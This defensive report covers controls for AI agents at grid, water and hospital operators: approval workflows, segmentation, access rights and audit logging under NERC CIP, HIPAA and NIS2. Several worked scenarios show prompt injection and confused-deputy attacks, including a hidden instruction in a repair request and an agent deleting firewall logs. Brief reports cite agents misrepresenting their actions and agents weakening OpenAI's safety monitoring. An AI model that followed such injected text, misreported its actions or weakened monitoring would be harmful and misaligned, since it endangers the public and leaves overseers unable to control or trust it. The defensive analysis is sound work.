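Experience makes people less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions, but it does not eliminate the risk. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and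 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

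People also check AI output less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer. This weakens CISA's advice to ask for AI outputs that explain themselves. CISA admits that it is an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for OT.

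#### Studies with better results

Other researchers have found much less blind acceptance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, automation bias (following a machine's wrong advice) occurred in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but may have made the resulting errors more severe. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples. Both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

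Studies disagree about automation bias partly because they tested different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine used online workers, who had little stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly.

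The order of work may also matter. The pathologists had made an initial assessment and were reluctant to abandon it, whereas Biro's physicians started from a finished draft. Approval screens normally present a finished proposal, so Biro's less encouraging result is probably the better guide to how approval will work.

Human review can still be very effective when people treat the output as a draft that needs checking. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Omissions were especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. A control-room operator has the same difficulty with a switching list that omits the step to earth the line.

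#### Control rooms and coding agents

There is far less evidence from control rooms. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure grid operators' trust and workload when they use an AI assistant to work out what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. The pilot had one participant, which is enough to test the method but not to estimate how many errors operators catch.

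The medical experiments may overstate how well approval would work in a control room, because they contain so many errors: four of Biro's 18 drafts were wrong. A planner who sees one bad proposal in a hundred has much more time to become complacent between errors. On the other hand, planners know their own network and have to live with the consequences of a mistake.

Software development offers some evidence of how approval changes over months of use. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and that share rose steadily with experience. Experienced users had moved from approving actions to supervising the agent as it worked, and they interrupted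 it more often than new users did, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports.

In August 2026 Anthropic made this kind of shift the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a classifier checks the agent's actions in new sessions, while enterprise customers still have to opt in. This may be reasonable for code, which developers can usually restore to an earlier version. But an operator that relies on human approval should check the default settings of any agent it buys, and again after each update.

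### The errors that remain

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the reviewers. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a year, 1% of them are wrong, and the people who approve them catch 60% of the errors:

10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 40

Staff would still carry out or approve 40 wrong actions a year. That number would be 70 if they caught only 30%, which is roughly how Biro's physicians performed, and 10 if they caught 90%. Reviewers also tend to catch a dose with a misplaced decimal point but miss a wrong dose that looks plausible, so the remaining 40 may include some of the most dangerous errors.

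Approval also takes staff time. At one minute per action, 10,000 approvals a year take about 167 hours. At five minutes, they take 833 hours, or roughly half of a full-time job. Reviewers will also reject some correct proposals. If they rejected 2% of the 9,900 correct ones, they would block 198 useful actions. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts, including physicians, are especially prone to overriding good advice. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

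The operator may still be better off with the agent. If staff doing the same work by hand would make 100 mistakes a year, 40 is an improvement. An operator therefore needs to know its staff's error rate before it can judge the agent's, and few public accounts of early deployments include a staff error rate.

### Actions that cannot wait for approval

Some events on the grid happen too fast for a person to make a decision. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. In the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the grid collapsed about half a minute after the first major losses of generation. A control-room operator could hardly have read and assessed an approval request in that time.

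Engineers have long approved automatic schemes in advance instead of approving each action. Under the NERC standard PRC-012, a reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, reviews certain automatic protection schemes before they enter service. Planners re-evaluate them at least every five years. Advance approval could also work for a narrow machine-learning system that chooses from a short list of emergency actions. A report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, mentions one such project, HADREC, which applies deep reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control.

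Advance approval works much less well for a language-model agent, because nobody can list everything it might do. Conventional protection is still the sensible choice for actions the grid needs within seconds. When there are several minutes to spare, a company could use live supervision with a veto, provided the action is reversible and someone is actually watching.

None of the three hypothetical agents needs to act within seconds. The outage agent plans weeks ahead, the dosing agent makes small hourly changes, and most prescription renewals can wait until the next day. Bed assignments are the most urgent, because if a ward manager has to approve each one but is busy with a patient, people may wait in the emergency department for a bed that is already free.

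### Keeping approval from becoming a formality

Critics argue that a human in the loop can give false reassurance. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person may keep formal responsibility for a decision while the AI system shapes that person's attention, confidence and judgement. This is a serious concern for control rooms because PER-003 leaves ultimate responsibility with the certified operator, even if the company expects that operator to approve a proposal every 30 seconds. If something goes wrong, the company can blame the person who clicked "accept", even though the workload it set made a proper check impossible.

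One remedy is to require approval only for actions that could seriously hurt someone. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 actions in the earlier example fit that description, and that they include 20 of the 100 errors. If staff review everything and catch 60% of errors, 8 dangerous errors get through. If they review only the 500 and use the extra time to catch 90%, 2 get through. However, all 80 minor errors then go ahead, compared with 32 before, so the total rises from 40 to 82. This is an improvement only if the minor errors really are minor and staff can reverse them.

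The operator can test whether its staff catch 90%. Airport security managers insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. The operator could similarly add a few proposals it knows are wrong, as long as the software prevents anyone from carrying them out. If staff accept most of them, the operator should stop counting approval as a strong safeguard.

Approvers may also do better if they form their own view first. In a randomised trial of 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system in which the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently, and the AI then synthesised the two. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, notes that AI support may help more in collaborative workflows of this kind. Forming a view first takes too long for every bed assignment,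 but a control-room operator could write down the critical switching steps before opening the agent's draft.

Some protection should not depend on the approver, such as hard limits in the pump's controller or a second chlorine analyser. If the second analyser stopped 80% of the 40 errors left in the earlier example, 8 would remain. But it must not share the first analyser's faults, and both could be wrong if they tested the same contaminated water sample.

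CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. Federal safety rules already require one such check of line crews, who must test a line that should be dead for voltage before they start work on it. The test can reveal a live line even if the agent drafted the wrong steps and the control-room operator approved them.

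## Segmentation and access rights

An approver who misses a bad proposal can let through only actions the agent is able to take. Operators limit those actions in two main ways. Segmentation divides networks into zones and restricts what may pass between them. Least privilege gives each person or program only the rights its task needs, such as permission to read one database but not to change it. Both practices are decades older than AI agents, and many of the resilience duties already require them in some form.

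### Why an agent needs both

A firewall at the edge of a control network can check a message's source, destination and sometimes the type of command it contains, but not whether a permitted sender has a good reason for sending it. In December 2015, attackers exploited this weakness to cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They used stolen staff passwords to enter through the distribution companies' remote connections, then opened breakers with the companies' own control software.

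The water utility has to permit a path from the dosing agent at Level 3 to the chlorine target at Level 2 so that the agent can change the target. If that path gives access to the whole controller, a faulty agent could also switch off an alarm or rewrite the pump's program. Least privilege would restrict the agent to changing only that target.

Access rights are not enough without segmentation. An intruder who breaks into the server that runs the agent can ignore the agent's permissions and attack any other machine the server can reach. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a customer-support agent with a scheduling component from another supplier. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent to reach account-management functions, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates the agents.

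### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held the company's billing records. Users had no such permission, but they could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, because the operating system had checked the compiler's rights but not the user's. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone steers into using its rights on their behalf.

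ASD's ACSC applies the term to its example of the hijacked purchasing agent. The attacker controls only a minor tool in the agent's workflow, but uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. In another example, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The insider has no right to delete logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them.

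Hardy's user needed a specific flaw in the compiler, whereas an attacker can try to misdirect a language-model agent through indirect prompt injection.

One remedy is to check the rights of the person asking as well as the agent's. If a contractor is allowed to request repairs only on certain lines, the calendar should reject the contractor's request for any other line, even though the outage agent is allowed to propose work on every line.

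This does not help when the person asking has the necessary rights but the instruction comes from someone else. If a planner who may edit the whole calendar asks the agent to process the morning's repair requests, and one contains a hidden instruction, the agent would follow it with the planner's authority. ASD's ACSC suggests separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The reader would see the contractor's text but could only fill in a form with the line, dates and crew. The actuator would receive only the form. A hidden instruction could still put a false date on the form, but it could not add a new kind of action.

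### Does the agent count as a grid asset?

CIP-002 classifies programmable devices, including their software and data, so a transmission company has to apply the 15-minute test to the server that runs the agent.

Because the test includes misuse, the company has to consider everything the agent's account can do, not just its intended job. The outage agent probably falls outside the definition, but that could change if its account can also edit today's entries. An intruder could bring an outage forward to this afternoon, and control-room operators who trust the calendar might start switching within minutes. The company could argue that the operators would notice the change, but it would have a better argument if the calendar rejected any entry from the agent dated within the next seven days. It could not argue that a second line would carry the load, because companies must ignore redundancy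 when applying the definition.

A server outside the definition may still be subject to the standards because of its location. A device that shares a protected network with a high- or medium-impact system has to meet many of the same requirements, since an intruder could use it to reach that system. A document-search agent would therefore require much more compliance work on the control centre's network than on the business network. In 2024, FERC staff recommended that companies assess the risks from these devices and consider stronger controls than the devices' category requires.

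### Perimeters and remote connections

CIP-005 expressly requires segmentation for high- and medium-impact systems. Their networked devices must sit inside a boundary called an electronic security perimeter, and all traffic across it must pass through access points that the company has identified. The company must document a reason for each kind of inbound or outbound traffic it permits and block everything else by default. An agent inside the perimeter that calls a model on the internet therefore needs a documented outbound permission, which an auditor can question.

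A person who connects from outside must go through an intermediate computer, with encryption and multi-factor authentication. These rules do not cover automatic communication between systems, and an agent's connection could count as either. An agent that connects every hour on a timer looks like one system exchanging data with another. But if an engineer at home asks the agent why a relay tripped and it then opens a connection, the engineer has arguably started the session, using the agent as an unusual remote access tool. The cautious choice is to route both kinds of connection through the intermediate computer.

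CIP-005 explicitly requires companies to be able to identify active vendor remote access and cut it off, including access with no person involved. A company must therefore be able to disconnect an agent that a vendor runs from outside the perimeter. CIP-003-9 has simpler rules for low-impact sites, where companies must permit only necessary traffic and be able to disable vendors' remote access.

A perimeter gives little protection against misuse of a connection it permits. MRO (2026), the regional body for much of the central United States and part of Canada, notes that FERC ordered that CIP-015-1's internal traffic monitoring be extended to access control systems outside the perimeter. *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, a post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that FERC approved the next version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. Such monitoring could reveal that an agent's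 server is contacting relays it never contacted before, but it would not reveal a harmful command that looks like the agent's normal work.

### Who may have access

CIP-004 is mainly about people. Before a company gives someone electronic access to a high-impact system, or to a medium-impact one with outside network connections, it must train them, check their identity and criminal record, and authorise the access based on need. Every quarter it must check that everyone with access is authorised, and at least every 15 months that each account's privileges are correct and necessary. When someone leaves, it must remove their remote access within 24 hours.

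The authorisation rules are written for individuals, and an agent has no criminal record to check. The 15-month review covers user accounts, so it would probably include the agent's account. But the text does not clearly require a company to authorise an agent as it would an engineer.

CIP-004 is easier to apply to the people who use the agent. Anyone who can direct the agent can do whatever its access rights allow, so the company should authorise them as if they had that access themselves. Likewise, an employee who may not open sensitive information about grid systems, such as a detailed network diagram, should not be able to get it by asking the agent.

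### What the 2026 federal audits found

FERC staff took a similar view in their report on the 2026 CIP audits, published on 13 October. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the audits covered several companies over the year to September 2026, and most of what auditors examined met the mandatory requirements. One of the report's three lessons was about access to grid systems and information through AI tools. Staff found that companies were increasingly embedding these tools in networks covered by the CIP standards. Companies generally had the tools under control but handled access in different ways.

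Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* explains that FERC uses the term "super intelligence tools" and gives ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples. FERC staff tied these tools to the parts of CIP-004 on granting access, revoking it and protecting information. They did not create a new standard, and the practices they suggest beyond existing standards are voluntary.

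The findings are mildly reassuring about office assistants but much less so about agents that can make changes, because general-purpose chatbots are probably easier to control. The sample was also small, and the audits are not public.

Keirsten Brager's post *AI Change Control* points out that an access approval assumes the tool will stay roughly the same until the next review. But someone may enable a new data connection, or the tool's account may gain rights, without anyone at the utility submitting a request. A change in permissions can turn a read-only assistant into one that submits or executes actions, and a utility that reviews privileges only every 15 months might not notice for more than a year. Brager suggests reopening the approval when the tool's identity, permissions or connected systems change, and recording its permissions before and after.

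### Hospitals, the EU and American water

The access control standard in HIPAA's Security Rule requires a hospital to give access only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. The standard therefore expressly requires the hospital to decide what its agent may open. The Security Rule does not specify how narrow those rights must be, but HIPAA's Privacy Rule requires hospitals to work out which information each staff role needs and make reasonable efforts to limit its access to that information.

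That principle suggests giving the hospital agent two accounts, one for assigning beds and one for renewing prescriptions. To assign a bed, the agent needs to know whether a patient is infectious, but not which drugs the patient took last year. To renew a prescription, it needs the drug history but not the bed list. If one account covered both jobs, an instruction hidden in a patient's message about a prescription could also cause the agent to move someone to another ward. Two accounts would prevent this only if the software that handles the message can't use the bed account.

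The current Security Rule does not mention segmentation, though the delayed HHS proposal would require it. For the hospital agent, segmentation would probably help less than narrower access rights, because the agent has to connect to the records system anyway. Segmentation would mainly keep an intruder on the agent's server away from other equipment, such as the ventilation controllers.

NIS2 lists access control policies among its ten areas. Its articles do not mention segmentation, but its non-binding preamble gives segmentation as an example of basic cyber hygiene. A 2024 EU regulation requires cloud providers and some other digital companies to segment their networks, control access by systems as well as people, and follow least privilege. The regulation does not bind the Hamburg water utility, but it is good evidence of the state of the art. If the utility lets its dosing agent write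 to a controller, it probably has an implied duty to use a separate network zone and narrow access rights.

Section 1433 of the US Safe Drinking Water Act requires neither segmentation nor limits on access rights. CISA's voluntary Cybersecurity Performance Goals recommend segmentation, and the agencies' guidance on AI in OT refers operators to them. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a booster station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA said they had probably exploited poor password security and the controller's exposure to the internet, both of which the goals address.

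| Duty | Segmentation | Limits on the agent's rights |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP, high and medium impact | Express | Express for the people who use it; less clear for the agent itself |
| NERC CIP, low impact | Express, but basic | Mostly recommended |
| HIPAA | Depends on the hospital's risks | Express; how narrow depends on the risks |
| NIS2 | Implied if the agent can write to OT | Express to have a policy; narrow rights implied |
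| Section 1433 | Recommended | Recommended |

### The architecture that the agencies prefer

CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data out, so the AI system never needs standing access to that network. When data must reach the business network, it recommends one-way transfer through audited staging buffers, holding areas where the operator can check what has passed through. Any new remote connection should use the operator's existing buffer zone between the business and OT networks.

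The strictest way to make data flow only out of an operational technology (OT) network is to use a data diode, which typically has a light transmitter on the OT side and only a receiver on the other. It has no hardware for sending a message back, so a stolen password cannot open a return path. A firewall that allows only outbound connections is usually cheaper but weaker, because the computer at the other end can still reply.

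ASD's ACSC wants each agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The operator should keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key not listed. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any rights they pass to another agent should expire.

The agencies also warn that attackers can steal keys that never change or that several agents share. An operator can reduce this risk with short-lived credentials, digital passes that expire after a few minutes or a single use, so a thief has less time to use one. But they do not prevent the confused deputy problem, because the agent holds a valid pass when someone misdirects it.

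### One repair request, step by step

Suppose a contractor asks the transmission company for a three-day outage to replace insulators on line A. With these controls, the outage agent could handle the request as follows:

1. Every five minutes, the control centre pushes breaker positions and line loads through a one-way link to a server on the business network. The agent reads that copy.
2. The contractor's request arrives through a web portal. A separate reader, with no other tools, turns it into a form with the line, the preferred dates and the length of the job.
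3. The outage agent presents its certificate. The identity service finds the agent in the registry and issues a ten-minute pass to read the calendar, the forecasts and the copied grid data.
4. The agent finds a suitable week in March and proposes an entry. Before a planner sees it, a gateway in front of the calendar checks that the entry is for line A, that this contractor may work on that line, and that the work starts more than seven days from now.
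5. A planner reviews the proposal alongside the other outages that week and accepts it. The gateway issues a single-use pass for that exact entry, and the agent adds it to the calendar.
6. The agent drafts the switching steps and saves them on the business network. A control-room operator reads them on a separate screen, checks them against live readings, and carries them out through the usual controls.

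Suppose the contractor's request contains a hidden instruction to take line B out of service in the same week and email a network diagram to an outside address. The form has no space for a second line. Even if the instruction changed "line A" to "line B" on the form, the gateway could check the form against the line the contractor selected in the portal. The agent also has no email tool.

A plausible lie is more likely to succeed. If the contractor writes that a ten-day job will take three days, the entry will pass every check, and the planner may book another outage for the following week. Stale data could cause a similar problem. If the one-way link fails on Friday, the agent might still be planning from Friday's grid data on Monday, so the server should timestamp each copy and the agent should stop if the copy is too old.

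### A read-only agent whose advice is always followed

Suppose an AI assistant in a control room can't operate any equipment, but the staff have followed its last 500 recommendations to open or close breakers. An attacker who controls its output could probably get a breaker opened within minutes. The control-room operator would then be a "confused deputy", someone with full authority to act who is tricked into using it for the attacker.

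The 500 acceptances do not prove that staff would follow bad advice, because every recommendation may have been right. Until tests with wrong recommendations show that staff reject them, the company should treat the assistant's server as a regulated asset under CIP-002.

Withholding write access still helps. An attacker who can send commands directly might open twenty breakers in seconds, whereas one who has to go through a person must get that person to take twenty separate actions, any of which might arouse suspicion. But a read-only agent can leak what it reads, so the company should also limit what it can read and where it can send its output.

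### A model in a vendor's cloud

If a vendor hosts the model, the operator's scaffolding sends it text and receives replies that may include requests to use a tool. The firewall log shows only an outbound connection, even though a computer outside the company determines the agent's next action. Blocking inbound connections therefore gives little protection if the scaffolding runs inside the OT network with write access. It is safer to run the scaffolding outside that network and give it only the data that the network pushes out.

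If a company sends a vendor sensitive information about grid systems, CIP-004 requires the company to control who at the vendor can obtain and use it. A hospital that sends patient data to a vendor needs a business associate contract. CISA advises operators to avoid sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models, and to ask vendors whether the product can run on site or without a continuous connection.

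FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) also raises concerns about grid companies' use of cloud services. *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*, a post by the security vendor Industrial Defender, quotes FERC staff as saying that companies using these services are unlikely to be able to demonstrate compliance. The CIP standards were written for devices that a company can list and control, whereas a cloud provider may run the software on machines that the customer never sees.

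One vendor may also serve many companies. In the 2026 audits, FERC staff found a parent company and a shared contractor that each controlled generation for several companies from one place. Each company had rated its own systems low impact, although together the systems met the medium-impact criteria. Ampyx Cyber makes clear that FERC did not attribute this to AI, but a vendor whose agent could change the output of thirty small solar farms would create the same problem.

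### An agent that uses an employee's login

Some office assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, work with the permissions of the employee who is signed in. For read-only work, this should prevent the assistant from showing employees anything they could not already open. But many employees can open far more than they need, including old shared folders they have forgotten, where an assistant can find a network diagram in seconds.

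Using an employee's login is harder to justify if the agent can make changes. An agent with an engineer's login gets all of the engineer's rights, when it may need only two or three. If the login requires a second factor, the engineer has to either approve each session or store the factor where the agent can use it, and storing it there largely defeats its purpose. If the engineer resigns, CIP-004 requires the company to remove the engineer's access, which stops the agent.

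It is better to give the agent its own account and record the person it is working for. The software would allow an action only if the permissions for the agent, the person and the current task all cover it. For example, the outage agent may be allowed to propose work on any line, but it could not propose work in the south for a planner responsible for the northern region. CISA also wants logs to distinguish an AI system's identity from those of people and ordinary machines.

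### What strict separation costs

One objection is that these restrictions remove much of the reason for having an agent. CISA itself lists the segregation of OT and IT networks among the difficulties of integrating AI. A dosing agent that receives only a one-way copy of the data can recommend a dose but can't set it, whereas K-water reports savings from a system that acts on its own. Strict rules may also lead staff to work around them. An engineer who can't get readings into an approved tool might photograph the screen and upload the picture to a public chatbot.

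One-way data has few drawbacks for slow work, though. The outage agent plans weeks ahead, so it doesn't matter that its grid data is five minutes old. Most of the early deployments don't need to write to OT either.

When an agent needs to write to OT, the operator can open a narrow path and keep the rest of the separation in place. For the dosing agent, a gateway could accept only one input, a target between 0.8 and 1.4, and reject any change of more than 0.1 in an hour. An intruder with full control of the agent would then need about six hours to move the target from one end of the range to the other, and could not use the gateway to disable an alarm. The gateway would also need a higher minimum after a storm.

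The objection is strongest for work that needs fast, two-way communication among many systems, such as autonomous grid control, where separation could remove most of the benefit. But Stewart and colleagues rank that use as having the weakest case for early adoption.

A town with three plant operators may lack the skills to maintain a gateway. It could instead give the agent exported readings and have an operator enter each new dose by hand, which might take a minute or two, a few times a day.

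## Audit trails and incident reports

Limits on an agent's access reduce the harm it can do, but organisations still need good records to investigate and report incidents. If a laboratory finds too little chlorine in the water, the utility has to work out whether the cause was a faulty analyser, the dosing agent, the plant operator who approved a change or an intruder. It may also have to tell a regulator within hours.

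An audit trail has to let someone else reconstruct what an agent read, decided and did, and on whose authority it acted. That person could be an inspector who arrives six months later, after the plant operator has left and the vendor has replaced the model.

### Security logs, explanations and audit trails

Operators already keep security logs, which help staff find intruders. These logs typically list logins, wrong passwords, blocked connections and malware. If an agent signs in properly and then picks a dangerous dose, the log shows nothing unusual.

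An agent's own explanation is not an audit trail, because the agent writes it after the fact. If an engineer asks a language model why it raised the dose, the answer will be fluent but may not match what led to the action. ASD's ACSC warns that some AI systems have given false information or misrepresented their actions, and recommends software that flags differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. The utility should keep the explanation, but only as a claim to check against other records.

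The utility also cannot count on reproducing a fault by running the agent again. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) points out that the result depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on an unpredictable model. The audit trail therefore has to record events as they happen.

### A record of one chlorine change

Suppose a storm reaches the water works at two in the morning, and the dosing agent proposes to raise the chlorine target by 0.3 milligrams per litre. That exceeds its hourly limit, so a plant operator has to accept the proposal. An adequate record of this invented case might look like this:

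| Item | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Task and time | Task 48213, opened at 02:10:07 on 14 January 2027 | Scaffolding |
| Identity | Dosing agent 1, using its own certificate | Identity service |
| Versions | Model 4.2.1; instructions, version 17; tool list, version 6 | Scaffolding |
| Instruction | "Keep disinfection adequate with the least chlorine", approved by the chief engineer | Scaffolding |
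| Inputs read | Water at 4.1 °C; cloudiness 42 units, up from 6 at midnight; chlorine 0.94 mg/l; sensor number and time for each | Plant database |
| Proposal | Raise the target from 1.0 to 1.3 mg/l | Scaffolding |
| Stated reason | "Cold, cloudy water needs more chlorine" (unverified) | Model |
| Limit check | Within 0.8–1.4, but more than 0.1 in an hour; sent for approval | Gateway |
| Approver | J. Brandt, plant operator, accepted at 02:13:40 | Approval screen |
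| Tool call | Set the target to 1.3 on chlorine controller 2 | Gateway |
| Result | Controller confirmed 1.3 at 02:13:52; analyser read 1.27 at 02:55 | Controller and plant database |

An investigator can use this record to tell the possible causes apart. If a laboratory sample from 02:10 contained 0.6 milligrams of chlorine, the analyser was wrong and the agent worked from a false value. If the controller confirmed 1.3 but the chlorine level never rose, the fault was probably in the pump or the chlorine supply. The record also shows whether Brandt had time for a real check before accepting, and three and a half minutes was enough.

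For a change within the agent's limits, the approver line would name the engineer who set those limits. If the agent also read a supplier's notice, the utility should store a copy of the notice, because it might contain a hidden instruction.

The security log for the same night might contain one relevant line, which records that the agent logged in at midnight.

### Logging under the grid standards

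NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires companies to log at least three kinds of event on high- and medium-impact grid systems: successful logins, failed attempts to log in or gain access, and malicious code. For high-impact systems and medium-impact control centres, they must keep these logs for at least 90 days where technically feasible. For high-impact systems, they must also review a summary or sample of the logs every 15 days to look for incidents they have missed. Companies must keep evidence of compliance for three years, but this can be a report of their log settings rather than the logs themselves.

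An agent could log in on Monday, change 200 settings by Friday and leave a single login entry, and the company would still have complied with the clause. The 90-day retention period is also short for the outage agent. If it makes a mistake in September about a repair planned for March, the company may have deleted the logs before anyone notices. If the agent's server falls outside the CIP definitions, CIP-007 doesn't require any logs.

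The next version, NERC's *CIP-007-7*, keeps this gap. It lists the same three kinds of event and the same 90 days. It requires logging "per system capability", the phrase that led FERC to ask for continued oversight of exceptions. The new version takes effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

### Logging under HIPAA, NIS2 and water law

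The audit controls standard in HIPAA's Security Rule requires a hospital to have ways to "record and examine activity" in any system that contains or uses electronic patient data. Activity includes logging in, opening a record and changing a prescription. The agent's scaffolding also handles patient data, so the hospital must log activity there as well as in the records system. But the rule does not specify how much detail to record, so a log could show that the agent renewed a prescription without showing which ward note it relied on.

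HIPAA also requires hospitals to keep the documentation it calls for, such as policies and records of required reviews, for six years. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers raw activity logs. Many hospitals keep these logs for six years anyway, which is prudent when an agent renews prescriptions, since a patient may not complain until long afterward.

Article 21 of NIS2 covers incident handling but does not mention logs. The 2024 EU regulation for cloud providers and other digital companies requires them, where appropriate, to log access to systems, administrator account activity, changes to critical configuration files, and any stop or pause in logging. They must protect the logs from unauthorised changes, synchronise clocks where feasible so that staff can match entries from different systems, and monitor the logging system independently of the systems it covers. This regulation doesn't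 bind the Hamburg water utility, but it may bind the cloud company that hosts the utility's agent.

The best argument that NIS2 implies a duty to keep audit trails comes from its reporting rules. After a significant incident, an operator must send the authorities a final report that includes the likely type of threat or root cause. A utility that recorded only logins could not tell whether a bad dose came from a false reading, a hidden instruction or a new version of the model. If an agent's mistake could cause a significant incident, the utility needs a record of the agent's inputs and actions. The EU's AI Act has separate record-keeping rules.

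Section 1433 requires no logs. Other federal rules require plants that treat river or lake water to report the lowest chlorine level entering the pipes each day. If an AI agent's decision made the chlorine drop too low, the official record would show the low level but not the decision that caused it.

| Duty | Logins | Agent's changes | Agent's inputs and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-007, high and medium impact | Express | Recommended | Recommended |
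| HIPAA | Express | Express for patient data | Express for patient records it opens; otherwise depends on the risks |
| NIS2 | Implied | Implied if a mistake could seriously disrupt the service | Implied in the same cases |
| Section 1433 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

### Protecting the records from the agent

Official guidance fills some of these gaps. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of users and ordinary machines. It also recommends that operators track which data leaves their systems, and under which identity. ASD's ACSC adds that logs should be human-readable and show which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

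ASD's ACSC also advises operators to give agents no write access to logs and to require a person to review and approve any request to delete them. The water works could have its gateway, controller and scaffolding send their log entries to a separate server that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. The agent would have no tool that could access that server. This setup would have prevented the harm in the agencies' example, where an agent deletes firewall logs because an insider asked it to "clean up".

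An agent might weaken monitoring even without an attacker. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. That happened at an AI developer, not at a utility or hospital, but it is a good reason not to let an operator's agent control the system that records the agent's actions.

Separate records also allow cross-checks. If the agent reports a target of 1.3 but the controller recorded 1.0, something failed between them. ASD's ACSC recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. The comparison is much weaker if both records come from the same scaffolding, because one fault could corrupt both.

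Tasks that involve several agents are harder to trace. In one of the agencies' scenarios, agents for planning, retrieval and execution work together to approve payments, and one payment is wrong. Each agent has only a partial log, so nobody can tell which one caused the error. A shared task number, like 48213 in the chlorine record, would at least let an investigator put the entries in order.

If a vendor runs the agent, the operator may not control the logs. In *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, Schlottmann advises grid companies to find out which logs a vendor-hosted tool provides, how the vendor introduces updates, and whether the company could get enough evidence to explain its controls to an auditor. The operator should settle these questions before it signs the contract and make sure it can still get the logs after the contract ends.

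### Can utilities reconstruct what their AI did?

Many utilities may be unable to produce such a record. In October 2026 Wilden cited an expert who believes most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. The article also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI.

This is one expert's opinion, not a survey, and it doesn't describe a specific incident in which an investigation failed. But it's plausible, because a grid company can comply with CIP-007 without recording any of the three things the expert mentioned. Also, most of the AI that utilities have publicly described only searches, forecasts or drafts, so until recently they had less reason to build a full audit trail.

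An article in Utility Dive argues that utilities without adequate documentation for their AI monitoring tools will have two bad options in an audit. They can admit that they can't explain the AI's decisions, which the article calls a violation, or try to reconstruct explanations afterwards, which may be worse. The warning about reconstructing explanations is sound, but the claim about a violation is too broad. Auditors can only enforce the text of a standard, and CIP-007 does not require a company to explain an AI system's decisions.

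State regulators may ask for more. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* proposes that any change to the state of the grid should trace back to a human decision or a human-approved protocol, with every step logged. AI could still monitor, detect and recommend at full speed. The proposal comes from an industry article and Arizona has not adopted it as a rule, but it would cover what CIP-007 leaves out.

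Schlottmann recommends that grid companies keep simple documentation for each AI tool they use in compliance work, including its business purpose, owner, access list, test results, version history and instructions for the staff who review its output. If staff rely on that output, the company should also be able to show which data the tool evaluated and what human review took place. This documentation can prove that the company managed the tool properly, but the company still needs an audit trail to show what the tool did at a particular time.

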